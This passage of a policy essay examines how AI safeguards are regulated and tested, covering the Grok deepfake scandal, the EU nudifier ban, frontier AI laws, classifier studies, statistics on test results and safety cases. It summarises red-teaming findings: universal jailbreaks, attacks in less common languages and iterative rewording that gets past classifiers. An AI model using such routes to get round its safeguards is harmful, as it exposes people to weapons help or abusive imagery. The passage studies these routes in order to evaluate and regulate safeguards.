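British law also limits what Ofcom can examine. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share material with one another. Many one-to-one chatbots fall outside it, so Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. When someone made a freedom of information request about X's response to Ofcom's enquiries, Ofcom cited an absolute exemption, which applies however strong the public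 interest in disclosure is. Outsiders therefore could not compare what X had told the regulator with what Grok did.

Before the scandal, the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and report the risks of their own services every year, and to reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" because it judged its controls to be adequate. X may have thought the duty did not cover a chatbot from another company, but Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the law covers both. If platforms can choose which systems to assess, they can leave out the ones with the weakest safeguards.

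### The European ban on "nudifiers"

Outrage over Grok helped produce a law that makes a product's legality depend on how good its safeguards are. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament wanted to ban systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, but exempt those with "effective safety measures", according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement. Parliament and the member states' governments then agreed on a ban. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* linked the ban to the anger over Grok.

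The final text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers systems that generate child abuse material. A developer may not offer a system in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make such images.
- Such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and correct misuse.

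The second rule applies to general image generators such as Grok. An introductory passage, which guides interpretation, states that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden images. Developers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. The passage also lists refusal training, classifiers and output controls among the possible measures.

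The word "demonstrably" makes the European rule considerably stronger than the American library law of 2000, which let libraries comply by buying any recognised filter. Under the European rule, having a classifier is not enough if it fails in ordinary misuse. But neither the rule nor the explanation sets a failure rate, names a test or requires anyone to approve the safeguard before release. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban after release, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

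The Reuters test would not be enough to prove a breach. The ban covers realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the explanation excludes partly nude pictures that do not show intimate parts. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit acts, and some of their images showed people in bikinis. A regulator would need a new test with requests for images that fall within the legal definition.

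Testing for child abuse material is also difficult because a test that defeats the safeguard produces an illegal picture. According to the explanation, the ban should not prevent legitimate "red-teaming", in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, where national law provides a defence. Without such a defence, an independent tester could commit a crime by checking whether a developer had complied.

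Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the ban's first day, and that nobody could verify their safeguards. One day is too early to judge enforcement. Authorities do not need to measure how well a filter works on sites whose whole purpose is to undress people, though they may have to check whether the site obtains real consent from the person shown.

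### Laws on the most dangerous capabilities

California, New York and the EU have also adopted rules for the developers of the largest models. These concern disasters such as a biological attack, so most of them would not have applied to Grok's pictures.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and review whether their measures are adequate. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no standard for classifiers or refusal systems and does not require outside testing.

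SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, which may protect a developer who sincerely believes in a safeguard it has tested badly. But a company that told the public its classifier stopped all weapons requests, when its own tests showed otherwise, would risk penalties under SB 53, whereas X-Stop's maker never faced such a law.

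New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new specialist office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and could learn to question their figures.

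The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of the code. The chapter commits developers of the most capable models to safeguards that remain robust when people try to defeat them. Developers must evaluate each model and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also generally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, for example if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

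| Rule | Must a safeguard exist? | Must the developer describe it? | Must anyone show that it works? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, publicly | No fixed standard | The developer and any evaluators it chooses; the attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes, publicly | No fixed standard | A state office; the attorney general can sue |
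| EU code, safety chapter | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, but the code sets no pass mark | The developer, usually independent evaluators, and the AI Office |
| EU nudifier ban | Yes, if the images are a foreseeable result | The ban contains no such duty | Yes, but with no set test or rate | National authorities and the AI Office, after release |

The lack of a pass mark is defensible because models and methods of attack change quickly, and a number fixed in law in 2025 could soon have become too lax or impossible to meet. But without a pass mark, much depends on whether officials have the staff and access to judge a developer's tests.

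### How well safety classifiers perform

Developers have better evidence for some safeguards than most of their public statements suggest. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the most detailed studies, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in early 2025. Their system checks users' requests with one classifier and the model's answers with another, and stops an answer partway if it becomes harmful. To train the classifiers, they wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects and had a language model generate examples from it. They concentrated on chemical weapons and similar dangers.

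Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that got through the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They also increased the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent. Anthropic published the underblocking rate, the added refusals and the cost for the same system, which few of the vendors in earlier disputes had done.

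The attacks in such a test all come from one generator, whereas a person can adapt after each failure. Someone who keeps trying has a better chance of success, as with the repeated face scans in Australia, though repeating a weak attack may achieve nothing if the classifier blocks every version of it. The test is also weak evidence of whether an answer that got through would have helped someone make a weapon.

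Anthropic therefore invited the public to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Over a week in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight questions, and one of the four had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that worked on every question. The system stopped almost 99 per cent of participants from getting through all eight. But one person with a universal method can pass it on, so the success of the best attacker matters more than the average. Record companies had made a similar argument about a single song left on Napster.

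*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the company's successor system, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first check that uses little computation examines all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic, about an eighth of the increase in refusals measured for the first version, though the two figures are defined slightly differently.

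At that rate, the classifier would still stop 500 of every million exchanges. If ten of those million sought help with a weapon and the classifier caught them all, only one refusal in 50 would be correct. The harm is smaller than in message scanning, because most people wrongly stopped lose an answer but are not reported to the police. Some will be chemists or students with a legitimate question.

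Government testers have found similar progress. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models and does not sell them, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, in the later one. The Institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Seven hours of expert work would discourage a casual user but not a well-funded group, and a comparison of two models cannot show that all developers improved.

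### Results that do not transfer

A classifier or refusal system helps only while it is running, and people who download a model with public weights, such as Llama, can leave the developer's filters out. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

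Removing the cyberattack material had an effect, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. A legislator who heard only about the removal might have assumed the new model was worse at it. The score measures what the model can do, so it cannot be compared with a refusal rate. It also does not show that the same approach would fail for biological weapons. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep, while some biological knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest.

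Developers also choose different safeguards and rules, as the Reuters comparison of Grok with its rivals showed. Even within one company, a result for a chemical weapons classifier is no evidence of how well other safeguards handle sexual images or suicide, because the classifier was not designed to recognise them.

How often a model refuses dangerous requests can depend as much on the language as on the developer. In a 2023 study at Brown University, GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 per cent of a set of dangerous requests in English. For 79 per cent of the requests, it gave harmful help in at least one of several less common languages. OpenAI has since replaced that model many times, so the rate does not measure how its current products behave. But a regulator in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur who receives a developer's English results still needs to ask for results in Indonesian or Malay.

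## Rules that require proof, and what proof an AI safeguard needs

A regulator who asks a developer for test results is in a stronger position if the law already requires someone to have them. American and British law impose such duties on expert witnesses, advertisers, public bodies and makers of software that detects illegal material.

### *Daubert* and the known error rate

The rule for expert witnesses comes from the US Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993). Families of children born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken while pregnant. The lower courts had rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court told trial judges to also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what standards govern its use, and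 its "known or potential rate of error", as quoted by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The families still lost when the case went back to the court of appeals.

The question about error rates suits filters well, but *Daubert* sets no maximum rate, and a judge may admit evidence with an unknown error rate if the answers to the other questions are good enough. The rule was already in force at the library trial of 2002 and the COPA trial of 2006. Judges decided both cases without juries, and judges in such trials often admit doubtful evidence and decide later how much weight to give it. A few lines of testimony could therefore become the finding that filters block 95 per cent of sexually explicit material.

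*Daubert* also applies only to expert evidence that somebody contests, so it would not have applied to the undisputed description of Claude's filters in *Bartz* (2025). It does not cover testimony to a legislature either.

### What sellers must be able to show

Companies that advertise in the United States need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, treats an unsupported claim as deceptive even if nobody has proved it false.

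In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, a Massachusetts company that had placed walk-through weapons scanners in more than 800 schools in 40 states. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had missed. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. Apparently the school could not get the high detection rate and the low false alarm rate that Evolv had advertised at the same time.

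A sports safety centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner, and Evolv called the centre "fully independent". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page version, which became public only because someone disclosed it by mistake. In the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but only 58 per cent of knives.

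Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. Some schools could also cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge the scanners for themselves.

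The second case involved an accuracy claim that was true for academic text but not for the writing most customers submitted. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or tested the model behind the tool. Norwegian students had made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it free of charge. They had trained it on summaries of academic papers, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT, and had measured the 98.3 per cent on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' published results showed an accuracy of at most 74.5 per cent, and the model recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

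The FTC was less careful with its own numbers. Its press release called the 53 per cent an "accuracy rate", although it was recall. The complaint also described the tool as barely better than a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a customer who only wants to know whether the detector will catch a piece of AI-written copy, but it understates the tool's overall performance. If the two figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half.

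The proposed order required evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado also had to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This disclosure requirement would be a good rule for AI developers generally, because a customer or an official could see, for example, that a figure came from academic summaries. The FTC approved the final order 3-0.

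Both cases ended in settlements, so no court examined the evidence. The FTC also acted late, after Workado had offered its detector since at least November 2022 and schools had been buying Evolv's scanners for years. The FTC polices what companies tell their customers, and a developer's statement to a Senate committee is not an advertisement, even if the same sentence on the company's website would be.

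### *Bridges* and the duty to find out

Equality law requires public bodies in Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and this duty applies before anyone has complained. South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). The software, NeoFace Watch, compared people passing a camera with a watchlist of 400 to 800 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, sued, arguing in part that the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities.

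The first court rejected this argument because nobody had shown that the software was biased. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this reasoning put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists to make a public body find out what it does not yet know, and the force had never tried to find out, either directly or through an independent check. The software's maker would not release details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty to a supplier.

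The force had offered figures of its own. A police constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false.

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

The constable saw no bias in this, and noted that two women on the watchlist with unusually generic faces had caused many of the false alerts. The Court of Appeal answered that the figures could not show whether the software was biased, because they covered only people who had set off an alert. To compare error rates, the force needed to know how many men and women had walked past, but it had deleted the pictures that would have shown this, to protect people's privacy. If a smaller share of the women than of the men walking past were wanted, the gap between 34 and 18 per cent could arise even with software that treated both sexes identically.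 The force needed a separate test, with volunteers whose sex and ethnicity were known.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested facial recognition software for the Metropolitan and South Wales police forces. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at stricter thresholds, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones. Whether the test found a difference therefore depended on the threshold, which no one could have learned from the argument about training data.

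In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the central question in *Bridges* as whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. The court put that burden on the government, so Bridges did not have to prove that software he could not inspect was faulty. This duty applies only to public bodies and covers discrimination, not overall accuracy. It governs how a decision is made, not what the decision is, and the same judges held that the police force's use of the cameras was proportionate.

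### Britain's accreditation scheme

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires approval before anyone can make a company use detection software. Under the Act, Ofcom may order an online service to search for terrorist material in public posts, or for child sexual abuse material in public posts and private messages. If it orders a specific product, Ofcom or a body it appoints must first have accredited that product against minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom sent ministers its advice on those standards in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

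In Ofcom's *[Draft] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), the version in its advice, accreditation is an audit in which a developer answers questions about technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintenance. Assessors give five points for an answer with robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with "notable limitations", and none otherwise. They convert the points to marks out of 100. The product needs at least 80 for its performance measurements, 40 for each other objective, 60 for each of the four areas and 60 overall.

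An 80 here is a judgement of how good the evidence is, not the percentage of abuse images the software finds. The COPA Commission's marks out of ten (2000) were also judgements. The draft requires developers to measure the false-positive rate and defines it correctly, but sets no maximum for it and no minimum for recall. A developer could pass with strong evidence on three-quarters of the questions about performance and half of the others, and notable limitations in the rest. One objective covers attempts to defeat the software, and taken alone it could pass with one strong answer and three limited ones.

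In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* set out a more demanding option, independent tests in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would run all products of the same kind on the same data. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom decided not to recommend them. Such tests would have been hard to arrange. Someone would have had to obtain a lawful collection of abuse material that developers had not already trained on, keep it up to date, and mix it with enough harmless material to resemble real traffic. Without independent tests, assessors grade tests that developers ran on data the developers chose, so two products with the same marks may have very different error rates.

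Other parts of the scheme are better. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) rejects a software company's suggestion that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom will accredit individual products and require them to qualify again at intervals. Before it orders a service to use a product, it will also consider an independent test of whether the product works with that service. If the Belgian court in the Scarlet case (2007) had considered such a test before ordering Scarlet to filter, it would have learned that Audible Magic's filter did not work on the company's network.

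### What a claim about an AI safeguard should state

None of these rules covers a developer that tells a regulator its chatbot now refuses dangerous requests. To fill that gap, a legislator could require eight pieces of information with every such claim. Each would have exposed a mistake in an earlier case.

| Information | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version, settings and means of access | *Bartz* (2025) described filters on the public Claude service; researchers later extracted books through the interface for software developers |
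| Harm covered, with a definition | An Australian minister (2009) presented perfect blocking of a list as perfect blocking of everything illegal |
| Test population | Workado (2025) applied results for academic summaries to marketing copy |
| Recall and wrongful refusals at the same setting, with intervals | Facebook's proactive rate (2021) left out every post the company had missed |
| Attackers' skill, time and tools | Australia's filter pilot (2009) never measured how many people could get round a filter |
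| Who designed, ran and paid for the test | Evolv (2024) allegedly helped to design its "independent" test |
| What outsiders may inspect | The US road safety agency withheld the data behind Tesla's 40 per cent (2017) for 641 days after a request |
| Date or change that ends the claim's validity | X-Stop (1998) blocked different sites within days of a test |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) similarly asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan further assessments after release, and explain why all this is enough. Stating the requirement first is sensible because a developer that tests first can choose a requirement its product already meets. The principles are voluntary and set no pass mark.

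All eight items fit into one paragraph. In this example, the developer and the numbers are invented:

> Version 4.2 of our classifier, at the setting used in our public app since 1 March, blocks requests for help with making nerve agents. It stopped 2,910 of 3,000 harmful requests that chemists wrote in English and Malay (97.0 per cent, 95 per cent interval 96.3 to 97.6). It wrongly refused six of 20,000 ordinary requests drawn at random from the app (0.03 per cent, interval 0.01 to 0.07). Ten experts then spent 40 hours each trying to defeat it, and one found a method that worked repeatedly. We paid a university laboratory to design and run the tests, and the regulator may inspect the laboratory's records. These results lapse on 1 September, or earlier if we change the model, the classifier or the setting.

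The longer statement would sound less reassuring than "Our safeguards block requests for chemical weapons", but an official who read it would know that 3 per cent of plainly worded requests got through, that the test did not cover Indonesian, and that one expert in ten bypassed the safeguards within a working week.

### What 3,000 blocked attempts prove

Developers sometimes report that no attack succeeded. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and the safeguard stops all of them. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

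(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts it gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

| Attempts, all blocked | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect score in 3,000 trials can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million similar attempts, and a popular chatbot could receive that many attempts. The true failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound of 1 in 1,000, or even zero. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

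The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers often write a few dozen prompts and have software produce variations. If 3,000 attempts consist of 30 prompts with 100 variations each, and the variations of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run about 30 trials. The bound is then close to 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to attempts like those tested, and people who want to defeat a safeguard don't choose their attempts at random. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the classifier, a tester who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding none that work. A million users who each tried one random wording would succeed about ten times in total. But an attacker can see which wordings come closest, change them and try again. Once one attacker finds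 a wording that works and posts it online, nearly all of the next million attempts could succeed, even though the tester's calculation was correct for random wordings.

The most informative test result about determined attackers, then, is how much effort a break takes, along with the skill and tools of the people who tried. Estimates of that effort are also uncertain. Anthropic's second system of classifiers (2026) withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a complete break. If breaks came at random at a constant rate, then by the rule of three they could still come as often as every 570 hours or so, about a week and a half of full-time work for a team of ten. Attackers who learn as they go could break the system sooner.

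Error rates are much more dependable for wrongful refusals than for missed harmful requests, because most people with innocent requests aren't trying to fool the classifier. A random sample of last month's traffic is therefore a good guide to next month's. A developer should be able to state its rate of wrongful refusals quite precisely, and has little excuse for leaving it out.

### From test results to a decision

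An official who learns that experts need 40 hours to defeat a safeguard still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries deal with such questions by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, works through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer first pays experts to attack the safeguards and records how long each successful attack takes. It then estimates how many people might try to misuse the assistant, how many would give up after a given amount of effort, and how much the assistant would help the rest. From these figures, the developer estimates the harm that would still occur with the safeguards in place, and it updates that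 estimate after release as people find new attacks.

The main benefit of a safety case is that critics can see which step they disagree with. Somebody who accepts the 40 hours may still reject the estimate of how many attackers would persist that long. But that estimate is largely guesswork, and a long calculation can make it look more solid than it is. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers are also tempted to assume safety when they write safety cases for products they want to release.

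### Objections to requiring proof

Developers can reasonably say that publishing test results helps attackers. Someone who reads that a classifier is weak in Malay knows which language to use. But the public can judge a claim without seeing the successful prompts. A developer can publish the rates, the hours of testing and the test population, give the prompts only to a regulator, and delay details until it has fixed the fault. The researchers who extracted books from commercial models (2026) waited 90 days before publishing. Much of the secrecy in earlier cases had little to do with attackers. The makers of library filters (2002) treated their block lists as trade secrets, and the suppliers in the Tesla and *Bridges* cases cited competition. Protecting a company from its rivals is a weaker reason to withhold safety evidence from a regulator.

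Testing also costs money, and how much depends on the claim being tested. A bad safeguard can be exposed quickly. If it fails one time in ten, 30 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and reporters found that Grok (2026) failed far more often than that. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A law could require a quick check of every safeguard and long tests only for those on which lives may depend. A small developer that can't afford the long tests could still make a more modest claim.

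The law prevents some tests. Anyone who checks whether an image generator produces child abuse material may commit a crime if the safeguard fails. Testers can use lawful substitutes, such as checking whether the model will undress adults, but a good result for adults is weak evidence about children. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can make such images. This is much better than relying on prosecutors to be lenient. The results will be less valuable if ministers authorise only developers, because nobody else could check the developers' work.

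The strongest objection to requiring proof is that governments cannot always wait for it. A safeguard with unknown accuracy may be better than none while people are being harmed, and a long demand for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. But officials who act early can say that the evidence is thin, require companies to collect data, and set a date on which the measure lapses unless the results support it. In *Bridges*, the first court thought it enough that the police kept reviewing the results while they were still trying out the cameras. The Court of Appeal replied that it is "all the more important" to acquire information before or during such a trial. The proposal in the EU for a validation plan before companies search for new abuse images is similar. Delay also matters less when the test is short, as it would have been for the governments that restored access to Grok.

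### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

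An evaluator inside the company can run the same prompts with each filter on and off, which nobody outside could do in the disputes over Claude and books. The evaluator can also check whether the company tested the version the public uses, and repeat the test after a change. Evaluators who control their own conclusions are also much more independent than the centre that tested Evolv's scanners, if the allegations about that test are right.

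Redaction weakens an outside assessment as proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which did not concern a safeguard, estimated how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still had to take the conclusion largely on METR's word. Relying on METR's word is better than relying on the company's, but the claim remains untested in the sense that matters to a court, because outsiders cannot inspect the evidence.

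Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas METR has access only by agreement with the company it evaluates. A legislature could narrow this gap while keeping secrets confidential by giving a regulator the unredacted report. It could also require the published version to state, for each redaction, the reason and whether the evaluator thinks the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.
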